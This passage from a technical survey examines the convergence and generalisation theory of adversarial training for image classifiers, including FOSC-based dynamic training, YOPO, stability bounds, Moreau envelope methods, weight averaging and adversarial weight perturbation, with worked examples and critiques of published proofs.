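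Near-ties are harder to dismiss. At $\theta=0.01$, the worst perturbation is unique and the gradient is correct, but a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to −0.09 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09. The step is too long, so a decaying learning rate helps, as it does with any kink in a loss.

Near-ties seem to be common in real networks. Cevher's talk slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, compare perturbations of the same image that the attack found from different starting points. The perturbations were clearly different, but their losses were similar and far above the loss on the unperturbed image. Such near-ties matter only if the perturbations also give very different weight gradients, which the comparison does not measure. If two perturbations exploit the same weakness of the network, their gradients may be nearly parallel, and training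 could use either one. This could be why the ordinary method works despite the false corollary.

### Dynamic adversarial training

An analysis that assumes ties away can go on to ask how accurate the attack must be. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measure the accuracy of the attack on each image with their first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For an image $x^0$, an attacked version $\hat x$, and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, it is

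$$c(\hat x)=\max_{\lVert x-x^0\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-\hat x,\nabla_xL\rangle=\epsilon\lVert\nabla_xL\rVert_1-\langle\hat x-x^0,\nabla_xL\rangle,$$

with the gradient taken at $\hat x$. This is the largest further gain in loss that a straight-line approximation predicts within the limit. Suppose that an image has two pixels, the limit is 0.1, the gradient is $(3,-1)$ and the attack has moved the pixels by $(0.1,0.02)$. The first pixel cannot go further in the useful direction. Moving the second to −0.1 should add 0.12 to the loss, so the FOSC is 0.12. It falls to zero when the gradient vanishes or when every pixel is at the limit on the side its gradient favours.

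Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and sorted attacked test images into 20 groups by FOSC. Groups with lower values had lower accuracy and higher loss, so FOSC tracks the strength of an attack within one network. It is less reliable for comparing networks, because it is proportional to the input gradient. The extremely confident networks that Croce and Hein described have very small input gradients, so FOSC is close to zero on them even if the attack has accomplished nothing.

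The FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues concluded that strong adversarial examples are easy to find early on and that the network overfits to them, but smaller input gradients at the start would also lower the FOSC. Another run gives more direct evidence: final robustness improved when they used the weaker FGSM attack for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards.

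Dynamic adversarial training starts with weak attacks and strengthens them gradually. It sets a target FOSC of 0.5 at the start and lowers it linearly to zero by epoch 100 of 120. PGD stops perturbing an image once its FOSC is below the target, or after ten steps. In the last 20 epochs, the method is practically the same as training with PGD-10.

### The bound and its floor

The convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues has three assumptions:

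- The gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the input change gradually. The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the weight gradient changes with the weights and with the input, and $L_{x\theta}$ limits how fast the input gradient changes with the weights.
- Within the permitted perturbations, the loss is strongly concave in the input: it curves downwards in every direction with curvature at least $\mu$, like a dome with a single summit.
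- The variance of the weight gradients is at most $\sigma^2$.

The guarantee depends mainly on strong concavity, which ensures that each example has only one worst perturbation. When the weights move by a distance $r$, that perturbation moves by at most $(L_{x\theta}/\mu)r$, so it cannot jump. The average worst-case loss $F$ is therefore smooth, with constant $M=L_{\theta\theta}+L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}/\mu$, and the gradient scattering described by Liu and colleagues cannot occur.

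The same assumption turns FOSC into a distance. If the FOSC of an attacked image is at most $\rho$, the image lies within $\sqrt{\rho/\mu}$ of the worst one, and its weight gradient is wrong by at most $L_{\theta x}\sqrt{\rho/\mu}$. Adding this error to the usual argument for plain SGD gives, for mini-batches of $B$ images and a suitable constant learning rate,

$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb E\lVert\nabla F(\theta_t)\rVert^2\le4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{BT}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\rho}{\mu}.$$

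The gradient-noise term has the same form as in the tuned bound for plain SGD, and it shrinks as the number of updates $T$ grows. The attack-error term does not depend on $T$, the learning rate or the mini-batch size, so only a more accurate attack can reduce it.

A one-weight example shows that the floor is real. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$, with $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, the slope of the worst-case loss is $2\theta-1$, and the best weight is 0.5. If the attack always stops 0.1 short, at $\delta=\theta-0.1$, training uses the slope $2\theta-1.1$ instead, and the weight settles at 0.55, where the true slope is 0.1. Further updates don't reduce that slope, even though the example has no gradient noise.

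Like ENGM's clipping bias, this floor remains no matter how many updates are run, but more PGD steps lower it, which takes more computation. Learned attacks, such as the recurrent network in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, would affect this bound only through $\rho$.

The theorem does not explain why dynamic training should start with weak attacks. The proof adds up the attack error of every update, so a varying $\rho$ enters the bound as its average. If PGD just meets the scheduled target each time, FOSC averages about 0.21 over the run. A strong attack from the first epoch would improve the guarantee by lowering its floor, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave a less robust network, so here too convergence on the training loss is a poor guide to robust accuracy.

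The measured gains were moderate:

| Network and training | Natural | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer, standard | 66.3 | 40.0 | 36.3 |
| Eight-layer, dynamic | 72.2 | 42.4 | 37.3 |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 |

On the WideResNet, the advantage shrinks from 2.9 points under PGD-20 to 0.5 under C&W, an attack named after Carlini and Wagner that Wang and colleagues optimised with 30 steps of PGD. The figures for standard training also match those Mądry and colleagues had published, so Wang and colleagues probably did not retrain that network, and differences in training details may account for part of the gap. The small networks were trained with momentum SGD and a learning rate cut in steps, while the theorem covers plain SGD with a constant learning rate.

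### Which assumptions fail for ReLU networks

A ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. This makes the gradients of the network's loss jump too, which violates the smoothness assumption. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing proofs that very wide networks are nearly smooth during training.

The strong concavity assumption fails more thoroughly. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the pixels (with the batch-normalisation statistics held fixed). Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so within each region the loss is convex in the pixels, meaning it curves upwards or not at all. The theorem requires it to curve downwards in every direction, so no positive $\mu$ satisfies the assumption.

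Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by appealing to work on distributionally robust optimisation. In that work, strong concavity comes from subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared size of the perturbation, which adds downward curvature. Ordinary adversarial training instead puts a hard limit on the perturbation's size, which doesn't add any curvature.

Smooth activations remove the jumps and allow downward curvature in places, but they do not guarantee it across the whole permitted range. If the loss were strongly concave, accurate attacks from different starting points would end near the same perturbation. The scattered perturbations in Cevher's slides therefore suggest that the assumption fails in practice too, or that $\mu$ is so small that the bound is useless, since $M$ and the floor both grow without limit as $\mu$ goes to zero.

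Even a linear classifier violates strong concavity, because its cross-entropy loss is convex in the input. Its worst perturbation is still unique if all its weights are non-zero, since the attack then moves each pixel as far as allowed in one direction. So ordinary adversarial training can have a well-defined gradient even where this proof does not apply, and a better theorem might assume a unique worst perturbation instead of strong concavity.

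### YOPO and optimal control

YOPO ("You Only Propagate Once"; Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the computation PGD needs by reusing most of each pass through the network. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) proved its convergence in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*.

Optimal control deals with steering a system over time. Here the layers of the network play the part of time steps, the weights are the controls, and the perturbation disturbs the starting state. The perturbation acts directly only on the first layer, so the gradient for the attack splits in two:

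$$\nabla_\delta L=J_0(x+\delta)^{\top}p_1.$$

$J_0$ is the derivative of the first layer's output with respect to the pixels, and $p_1$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Only $p_1$ requires a pass through the remaining layers. YOPO-$m$-$n$ computes $p_1$ with a full pass, keeps it fixed for $n$ updates of the perturbation, and repeats this $m$ times. With $m=5$ and $n=3$, it updates each image's perturbation 15 times using five full passes.

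The fixed $p_1$ becomes outdated as the perturbation moves. In the extreme case where the first layer is a convolution without its activation, $J_0$ is constant, so all $n$ updates point the same way. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, they amount to one update $n$ times as long.

Seidman and colleagues use nearly the same assumptions as Wang and colleagues and obtain the same gradient-noise term. Their floor is proportional to

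$$a\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L_{xx}}\Big)^{mn+1}+b\,(n-1)^2,$$

where $L_{xx}$ limits how fast the input gradient changes with the input, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The part with $a$ is the error from stopping the attack early, and it shrinks as the total number of updates $mn$ grows. The part with $b$ is the error from the outdated gradient, and it grows with $n$. Suppose that $m=10$, $\mu/L_{xx}=0.1$, $a=1$ and $b=0.01$. The floor is 0.31 at $n=1$, 0.08 at $n=3$ and 0.16 at $n=5$, so a few reused updates help and too many do harm.

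Seidman and colleagues saw this pattern on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With $m$ fixed at 5 or 10, robust accuracy after ten epochs fell quickly once $n$ passed a certain point. This supports the bound's account of outdated gradients, but one could also predict from a much simpler argument that reusing an old gradient for too long is harmful.

The proof needs two corrections. One lemma assumes that the mean squared input gradient is at most some value $s$ and concludes that the error in the weight gradient is proportional to $s$. The error should be proportional to $\sqrt s$, since a mean square of 0.01 allows a typical gradient length of 0.1. This correction makes the floor proportional to $1/\mu^2$ instead of $1/\mu$ but does not change the roles of $m$ and $n$.

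The other, more serious problem is that the proof measures the quality of the attack by the length of the input gradient, which is zero at a maximum inside the permitted range but generally not at one on its edge. For example, the loss $4\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1 is strongly concave and has its maximum at $\delta=1$, where the slope is 3. No attack can bring that slope to zero, although the theorem implies that a long enough one would. The guarantee therefore holds only if the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the limit, but strong attacks usually push many pixels up to it. FOSC avoids this problem because it is zero at a maximum on the edge. Seidman and colleagues also explicitly exclude ReLU, since their proof requires differentiable layers.

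### Updating the weights and the attack together

Dynamic training and YOPO both run a fresh attack before each weight update. Another approach treats the weights and the perturbations as two players of one game. It takes small gradient descent steps on the weights and small gradient ascent steps on the perturbations, either alternately or together. The simplest version, gradient descent-ascent, fails on the objective $\theta\delta$ when $\theta$ and $\delta$ are unbounded. Each simultaneous step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the solution, $(0,0)$, by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% a step and is about 145 times as large after a thousand steps.

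Training with larger updates can also fail to converge. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a linear classifier on a simple model of robust and non-robust features, training may never settle if the classifier and the attacker repeatedly make their best replies to each other. This can happen even though the game has a unique equilibrium, where the classifier is provably robust. However, a best reply means refitting the classifier completely to the current perturbations, which is a much larger change than one SGD update.

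Smoothed gradient descent-ascent damps the spiral with a second copy of the weights, $z$, which follows them slowly:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\big(\nabla_\theta L+p(\theta_t-z_t)\big),\qquad z_{t+1}=z_t+\beta(\theta_{t+1}-z_t).$$

The perturbation still takes an ordinary ascent step. The pull towards $z$ damps the motion, so with small steps the variables in the $\theta\delta$ game spiral inwards. Theory for this method assumes that the loss is concave in the perturbation, but not necessarily strongly concave, which allows flat directions. ReLU networks with cross-entropy still do not meet this assumption, because their loss is convex in the pixels within each region where the network is linear.

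An optimistic update has the same effect through extrapolation. It replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$ to anticipate the other player's next move. In the $\theta\delta$ game at a learning rate of 0.1, the variables then move about 0.5% closer to the equilibrium at each step instead of further away.

One drawback of these methods for adversarial training is that the perturbations they store go out of date. Taking one ascent step at a time requires storing a perturbation for every training image, which takes only about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. But each image comes up once per epoch, so some 390 weight updates pass before its perturbation is used again, usually with a different random crop or reflection of the image.

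### ALSO

ALSO (Adaptive Loss Scaling Optimizer) avoids this difficulty because its adversary controls only a short list of importance weights on the data. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, designed it for uneven datasets, such as those with rare classes. ALSO divides the data into $c$ groups with importance weights $\pi_i$ that sum to one. The network minimises the weighted loss, while the adversary shifts importance towards groups with high loss to maximise the weighted loss minus a penalty. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the importance weights have moved from their reference values.

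Apart from the extrapolation, the adversary's update multiplies each $\pi_i$ by an exponential of that group's loss, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three groups start with equal importance and have losses of 0.5, 1 and 2, a step size of 0.5 gives new importance weights of 0.23, 0.29 and 0.48. The penalty counteracts further shifts, so no single group can receive all the weight. Adam updates the network's weights, with the optimistic extrapolation applied to the gradient.

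The inner problem is strongly concave by construction, because the loss is linear in $\pi$ and the penalty adds curvature. ALSO therefore meets the condition that the analyses of dynamic training and YOPO had to assume. But its proof treats each example's loss as a fixed smooth function of the network's weights, so it doesn't cover a search for worst-case pixel changes. ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption here too.

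In the robust-training experiment, Feoktistov and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for one epoch, then continued training on images altered by standard transformations or the FGSM attack. The ALSO optimiser adjusted how often each alteration appeared in training. It achieved higher average accuracy across the alterations than AdamW and several other reweighting methods. The experiment gives little evidence about robust accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, because FGSM was the only gradient-based attack and an average can hide a severe weakness to any one alteration.

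### Reading the rates

According to the theorem for ALSO, the expected squared length of the gradient falls to $e^2$ in a number of updates proportional to $1/e^2$, provided that the mini-batches have size proportional to $\sigma^2/e^2$. The squared length after $T$ updates is therefore of order $1/T$, a much faster rate per update than the $1/\sqrt T$ of dynamic training and YOPO. However, halving the gradient's length takes four times as many updates, each with four times as many examples, or 16 times the computation. Plain SGD needs the same increase.

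Semi-implicit hybrid gradient methods, another family of joint updates, are claimed to converge at a rate of $O(1/K)$ after $K$ updates, compared with $O(1/\sqrt K)$ for dynamic training and YOPO. If these rates refer to the squared length of the gradient, the lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues rules out a guarantee of $O(1/K)$ across all smooth losses when gradients are noisy and the mini-batch size is fixed. The bound also applies to adversarial training, because natural training is the special case in which the only permitted perturbation is zero. In that case, an $O(1/K)$ rate must rely on exact gradients, growing mini-batches or some further assumption. Full-batch gradient descent already achieves this rate on a smooth loss.

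| Method | Main assumptions | What the theory guarantees | Rate | Role of gradient variance | Largest robust-training experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic training | Smooth loss, strongly concave in the input | Small squared gradient of the worst-case loss, down to a floor set by FOSC | $1/\sqrt T$ | Noise term proportional to $\sigma$ | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 |
| YOPO (Seidman and colleagues) | As above, with differentiable layers and the worst perturbation inside the limit | The same, down to a floor set by $m$ and $n$ | $1/\sqrt T$ | Noise term proportional to $\sigma$ | MNIST classifier |
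| ALSO | Loss smooth in the weights; the penalty supplies concavity | Small squared gradient of the worst-weighted loss | $1/T$, with growing mini-batches | Mini-batch size proportional to $\sigma^2$; number of updates also grows with $\sigma$ | Small convolutional network, MNIST |
| DDi | Loss smooth in the weights; worst perturbations known | A direction that lowers the worst-case loss for a small enough step | None | None | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 |

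Every rate in the table depends on the gradient variance. Accounting for the attack adds an error term to the guarantee but does not change that variance.

### A perfect attack on the wrong loss

These theorems measure an attack's error by cross-entropy, so even an attack with no error could be weak. Cevher's lecture gives an example with four classes. One perturbation makes the network assign a probability of 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to another, so the network misclassifies the input. A different perturbation gives the correct class 0.26 and the others 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network still classifies it correctly. The cross-entropy is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so an attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose the second perturbation, even though only the first causes a mistake.

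For each wrong class, BETA ("best targeted attack") searches for the perturbation that raises that class's score furthest above the correct one. It keeps the perturbation with the largest margin, and the network then minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image. Because the attack and the network optimise different objectives, Danskin's theorem does not apply, and neither do the min-max guarantees that rely on it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attack needs nine searches per image.

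Cevher compares BETA with PGD training on CIFAR-10. APGD is the version of PGD with an automatic step size that AutoAttack uses.

| Training | Natural, best | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, last | APGD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 45.3 |

At ten steps, BETA training almost eliminates robust overfitting, but its best checkpoint is no more robust than that of PGD training. ENGM's advantage was also largest at the last checkpoint, but BETA's results show that a large reduction in robust overfitting does not require a new outer optimiser. The 20-step version of BETA gains 0.9 points under APGD but uses about 18 times as much attack computation.

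## Methods that aim at stability and flat minima

The convergence guarantees for ENGM, dynamic training and YOPO all concern the loss on the training images. Robust overfitting appears on the test images while that loss is still falling, so explaining it requires a theory of the gap between training and test loss. One theory uses uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model depends on any single training example. Another is that flat minima, where the loss changes little around the final weights, generalise better than sharp ones. Both have led to changes in how the weights move during training.

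### Uniform stability

Take a training set $D$ of $n$ images and a second set $D'$ that differs from it in one image. Train on both with the same algorithm, and write $\phi_z(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss on image $z$. The algorithm is uniformly stable at level $s$ if, for every such pair of sets,

$$\sup_z\ \mathbb E\big[\phi_z(\theta_D)-\phi_z(\theta_{D'})\big]\le s,$$

where the expectation covers the algorithm's random choices. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, rely on a standard theorem by which the expected gap between test and training loss is then at most $s$. The reason is short. The image that appears only in $D'$ is new to the first model and familiar to the second. Averaged over random draws of the data, the first model's loss on it is the test loss and the second model's is the training loss, and stability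 keeps these within $s$ of each other.

To find $s$ for plain SGD, run it on both sets with one image per update and follow the distance between the two settings of the weights. Let $G$ be the greatest length that any gradient can have. With probability $1/n$ an update draws the image that differs, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta G$. Otherwise both runs use the same image. If the loss is convex in the weights and smooth, and the learning rate is at most $1/M$, such an update never moves the two settings further apart. The expected distance therefore grows by at most $2\eta G/n$ per update. Moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the loss by at most $Gr$, so after $T$ updates

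$$\text{gap}\le\frac{2G^2}{n}H,\qquad H=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

Doubling the number of images halves this bound.

### The term that more data does not shrink

The adversarial loss is not smooth, so two runs can move apart even when they draw the same image. In the one-weight example of Liu and colleagues, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as the weight passes zero. If one run is at 0.001, the other is at −0.001, and the learning rate is 0.1, one step moves the first to about −0.079 and the second to about −0.021. The distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.058.

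By the bound of Liu and colleagues, the jump is at most $\nu=2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$, and each update can add $\eta\nu$ to the distance. Xiao and colleagues obtain

$$\text{gap}\le G\Big(\nu+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)H.$$

The new term is proportional to the perturbation size and does not contain $n$. It disappears in natural training, and also when the loss is strongly concave in the input, because the adversarial loss is then smooth. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) proves a similar dependence on perturbation size and number of updates for convex losses when several connected machines share the training.

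Xiao and colleagues offer this as an account of robust overfitting. If the best weights lie at a distance $R$ from the starting point, the test loss exceeds its minimum by at most

$$\frac{R^2}{H}+\eta G^2+G\Big(\nu+\frac{2G}{n}\Big)H$$

at a constant learning rate. As training continues, the first term falls and the last one rises. Their sum is smallest when $H=R/\sqrt{G(\nu+2G/n)}$. Without $\nu$, more data would push this best stopping point ever later. With $\nu$, it stays below $R/\sqrt{G\nu}$ even for an unlimited supply of images.

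The claim about data needs a qualification, because for a fixed number of updates the whole bound does go to zero as the dataset grows. The two runs are identical until one of them draws the image that differs, and the probability of that within $T$ updates is at most $T/n$, so $\nu$ can be multiplied by $\min(1,T/n)$. The extra term remains if the number of updates grows with the dataset, as it does in training for a fixed number of epochs.

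### How well the account fits

An upper bound that grows with training does not prove that the gap grows. Xiao and colleagues also give a lower bound, of order $\eta\nu\sqrt T$, on how far apart the weights of the two runs can end up. They derive it for an artificial loss, and weights that are far apart may still have the same test loss.

The bound also grows at the wrong time. In the usual recipe of 120 epochs, the learning rate is 0.1 for the first 75, which contribute about 98% of $H$. Nearly all of the bound's growth therefore comes before the first cut in the learning rate, but robust accuracy starts to fall shortly after it. The bound is also far too large. Dabouei and colleagues measured a mean gradient norm of 10 at 8/255, which is a low value for $G$ because $G$ is a maximum. Even with $G=10$, the term $2G^2H/n$ alone allows a gap of 12 on CIFAR-10, while guessing at random among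 ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Deep networks are not convex in their weights anyway, and the version of the theorem for non-convex losses assumes a learning rate that shrinks as $1/t$.

In a corollary, Xiao and colleagues add the attack's error to $\epsilon$ and conclude that training with weak attacks generalises worse. For convex losses, the added error is unnecessary. The jump arises because two nearby settings of the weights lead to different perturbations of the same image, and these are at most $2\epsilon$ apart however poor the attack is. The jump depends on how far the perturbation moves when the weights change. Fixed random noise is a very weak attack, but it causes no jump because it ignores the weights.

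Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, base their analysis on this sensitivity, which they call expansiveness. They define it as the largest ratio of the change in the perturbation to the change in the weights, ignoring weight changes below a small cutoff. They attribute large expansiveness to the sign function in PGD, which reverses the step at full size when the gradient at a pixel passes from slightly positive to slightly negative. They replaced the sign function with a smooth curve, $\tanh(\gamma x)$, and found that gentler curves gave smaller gaps between training and test error. But gentler curves also weakened the attack, and networks trained with the weaker attacks could remain vulnerable to ordinary PGD even on the training images. A smaller gap therefore need not mean a more robust network.

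Tian and Mao object that the earlier bound does not vanish as the dataset grows. Their own bound does vanish in many cases, though not when ordinary PGD with the sign function defines the test loss. But for non-convex losses it contains a sum of powers of a number that is 2 or more, so the bound at least doubles with every update, and sixteen updates are enough to cancel the benefit of 50,000 images.

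Neither analysis rules out other explanations of robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several, including networks' limited expressive power and the influence of particular subsets of adversarial examples. The latter fits Lee and colleagues' finding about hard images.

### Moreau envelope-A

The stability account suggests a remedy, which is to remove the effect of the jumps. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, do this with Moreau envelope-A (ME-A), where A stands for any ordinary optimiser, in practice SGD. They add a second copy of the weights, $u$, and a penalty on the distance between the copies:

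$$\min_u\ \min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i(\theta)+\frac p2\lVert\theta-u\rVert^2.$$

The penalty does not change the best solutions, because it is zero when $u=\theta$. Minimising over $\theta$ for each fixed $u$ gives the Moreau envelope of the loss, which is smooth even if the loss has kinks. For the one-weight loss $|\theta|$ with $p=1$, the best $\theta$ is $u$ moved towards zero by 1, or zero if $u$ is within 1 of zero. The envelope replaces the kink at zero with a smooth curve, equal to $\tfrac12u^2$ for $u$ between −1 and 1 and $|u|-\tfrac12$ outside.

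ME-A repeats two steps:

1. With $u$ fixed, it makes $N$ updates of $\theta$ by SGD on the penalised loss, which adds $p(\theta-u)$ to each gradient. This works like weight decay towards $u$ instead of towards zero.
2. It moves $u$ part of the way to the new weights, $u\leftarrow\tau_tu+(1-\tau_t)\theta$, where $\tau_t=1-a_tp$ and $a_t$ is the step size for $u$.

Smoothed gradient descent-ascent also keeps a second, slowly changing copy of the weights. Xiao and colleagues suggest using one epoch of SGD as the first step, so ME-A needs almost no extra computation. They set $a_t=1/(pt)$, which gives $\tau_t=(t-1)/t$ and makes $u$ the plain average of the weights the first step has produced so far.

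The stability proof works on each step separately. Replacing one training image changes the average gradient by at most $2G/n$. The penalty has curvature $p$, so for a convex loss the exact minimiser of the first step shifts by at most $2G/(np)$, with or without kinks. The second step is gradient descent on a smooth function, which does not amplify the difference. If SGD stops within a distance $e$ of the exact minimiser, the bound for convex losses is

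$$\text{gap}\le G\Big(\frac{2G}{n}+2pe\Big)\sum_ta_t.$$

For non-convex losses, Xiao and colleagues assume weak convexity, meaning that adding $\tfrac l2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for some constant $l$ makes the loss convex. The adversarial loss has this property if the underlying loss is smooth. With $p$ greater than $l$ and $a_t$ shrinking as $1/t$, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{G^2T^q}{\min(l,p-l)\,n},\qquad q<1,$$

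where $T$ now counts the moves of $u$. Their corresponding bound for SGD has a further term of order $GT^q\epsilon$.

Both results for ME-A require $e$ to shrink roughly as $1/n$. After $N$ updates, SGD's distance from the minimiser falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, so the first step needs on the order of $n^2$ updates. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion, ignoring constants, while an epoch with mini-batches of 128 has about 390. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm as run in practice. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that deep networks may not be weakly convex.

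### What ME-A achieved

In a first experiment, Xiao and colleagues fitted a ten-dimensional vector $w$ to Gaussian data with the loss $\lVert w-z\rVert_1$. As the number of samples grew from 10 to 100,000, the reported generalisation gap went to zero for ME-A but not for SGD. If that gap is the difference between test and training loss, the result for SGD is hard to believe, because for any $w$ near the centre of the data, the average loss over 100,000 samples lies within a few hundredths of its expected value. The reported gap probably includes the error left by SGD not settling at the minimum. The example also shows that an algorithm can lack uniform stability and still have a tiny generalisation gap.

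The adversarial experiments used PGD with perturbations of size 8/255 on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Over 200 epochs, robust test accuracy under SGD began to fall at around epoch 100, when the learning rate was cut. With ME-A it did not fall. Xiao and colleagues then tested WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with and without additional images that another network had labelled:

| Training loss | SGD | ME-A | SGD, extra images | ME-A, extra images |
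|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 50.80 | 51.66 | 58.41 | 59.14 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 55.23 | 59.45 | 62.76 |

ME-A adds less than a point with the ordinary adversarial loss and 3.3 points with TRADES, while the extra images add about 7.5 points in every case. The two gains add up almost exactly when combined, which Xiao and colleagues take as support for a bound with separate terms for robust overfitting and sample size. However, two unrelated improvements could add up in the same way. The SGD baseline comes from earlier work by Gowal and colleagues, so other differences in training may contribute to the gains.

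In a further experiment by Xiao and colleagues, ME-A's gain seems to come from averaging the weights, while the penalty that the proof depends on adds little or nothing. They varied $p$ from 0 to 100,000 on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss, and robust accuracy under an unnamed attack stayed between 62.4% and 63.9%, with no trend. At $p=0$, where the penalty vanishes and the theorem no longer applies, it was 63.2%. With ordinary gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty alone overshoots once $p$ is in the tens, so very large values should have made training diverge. The implementation may have treated the penalty differently. Changing $\tau$ had a large effect, with accuracy rising from 56.9% at $\tau=0$ to 58.3% at 0.5, 62.6% at 0.9 and 63.2% at 0.995.

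### Weight averaging

Averaging without the penalty is an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues published in 2018 for natural training. The optimiser updates $\theta$ as usual, and the program keeps

$$u\leftarrow\tau u+(1-\tau)\theta$$

on the side and uses $u$ for testing. The cost is one more copy of the weights, about 45 megabytes for ResNet-18, and one addition per weight. The average never influences the attack or the gradients, so the training run itself stays the same.

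Averaging SGD's positions helps when the loss has kinks. On the loss $|\theta|$ with a learning rate of 0.1, SGD can jump between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, while the average of its positions approaches the minimum at zero. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging also promotes stability. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate, averaging over the whole run roughly halves their bound on the gap, but the term with $\nu$ remains. Early stopping lowers the same bound by reducing $H$. A smaller bound is useful only if the training loss is also low, because not training at all would lower the bound too.

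Averaging works much better in practice than a factor of two in a loose bound would suggest. Xiao and colleagues report that SWA reaches robust accuracy comparable to ME-A, although it lacks ME-A's guarantee. In Pan's experiments on catastrophic overfitting, the running average of the weights was still robust after the current weights had collapsed.

### Perturbing the weights before each update

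Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images. It looks for weights whose loss stays low when an adversary shifts them by some $v$ from a permitted set $V$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v\in V}\ \mathbb E\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

An update first runs PGD on the images at the current weights. It then keeps those images fixed and moves the weights uphill, to $\theta+v$. Finally it computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

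$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

If AWP computes $v$ with one gradient step, it adds one forward and backward pass to each update. With PGD-10, that makes 12 passes per update instead of 11, or about 9% more computation.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest AutoAttack gains from AWP, which it combined with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.7% for ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for WideResNet-34-10. On CIFAR-100, the WideResNet's robust accuracy rose from 26.9% to 28.5%. Natural accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point in either direction. AWP changes only the point at which the gradient is computed, so it can be combined with other outer optimisers, including ENGM.

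Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues proposed for natural training at about the same time, has the same structure without the attack on the images. It minimises the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights. To a first approximation, the loss rises fastest along the gradient, so the update is

$$v=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert},\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+v).$$

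This doubles the computation in natural training, but in adversarial training with PGD-10 it takes no more computation than AWP. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes SAM as minimising the loss and its sharpness together. Suppose that one minimum has curvature 1 and another has curvature 100. The highest loss within a distance of $\rho=0.1$ exceeds the minimum by 0.005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so SAM's objective is lower at the flat minimum unless the sharp one has a loss more than 0.495 lower. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) credits SAM with better natural generalisation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but those results don't measure robust accuracy.

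### From flatness to a bound on test error

PAC-Bayesian theory offers a proven link between tolerance to weight changes and test error. It adds random noise $\xi$ to the trained weights and compares the resulting distribution with one chosen before seeing the data. Jin and colleagues use a result of this kind by Neyshabur and colleagues. If the noise is unlikely to change the network's scores by much, then with high probability

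$$\text{test error}\le\text{training margin error}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\omega)}{n-1}}.$$

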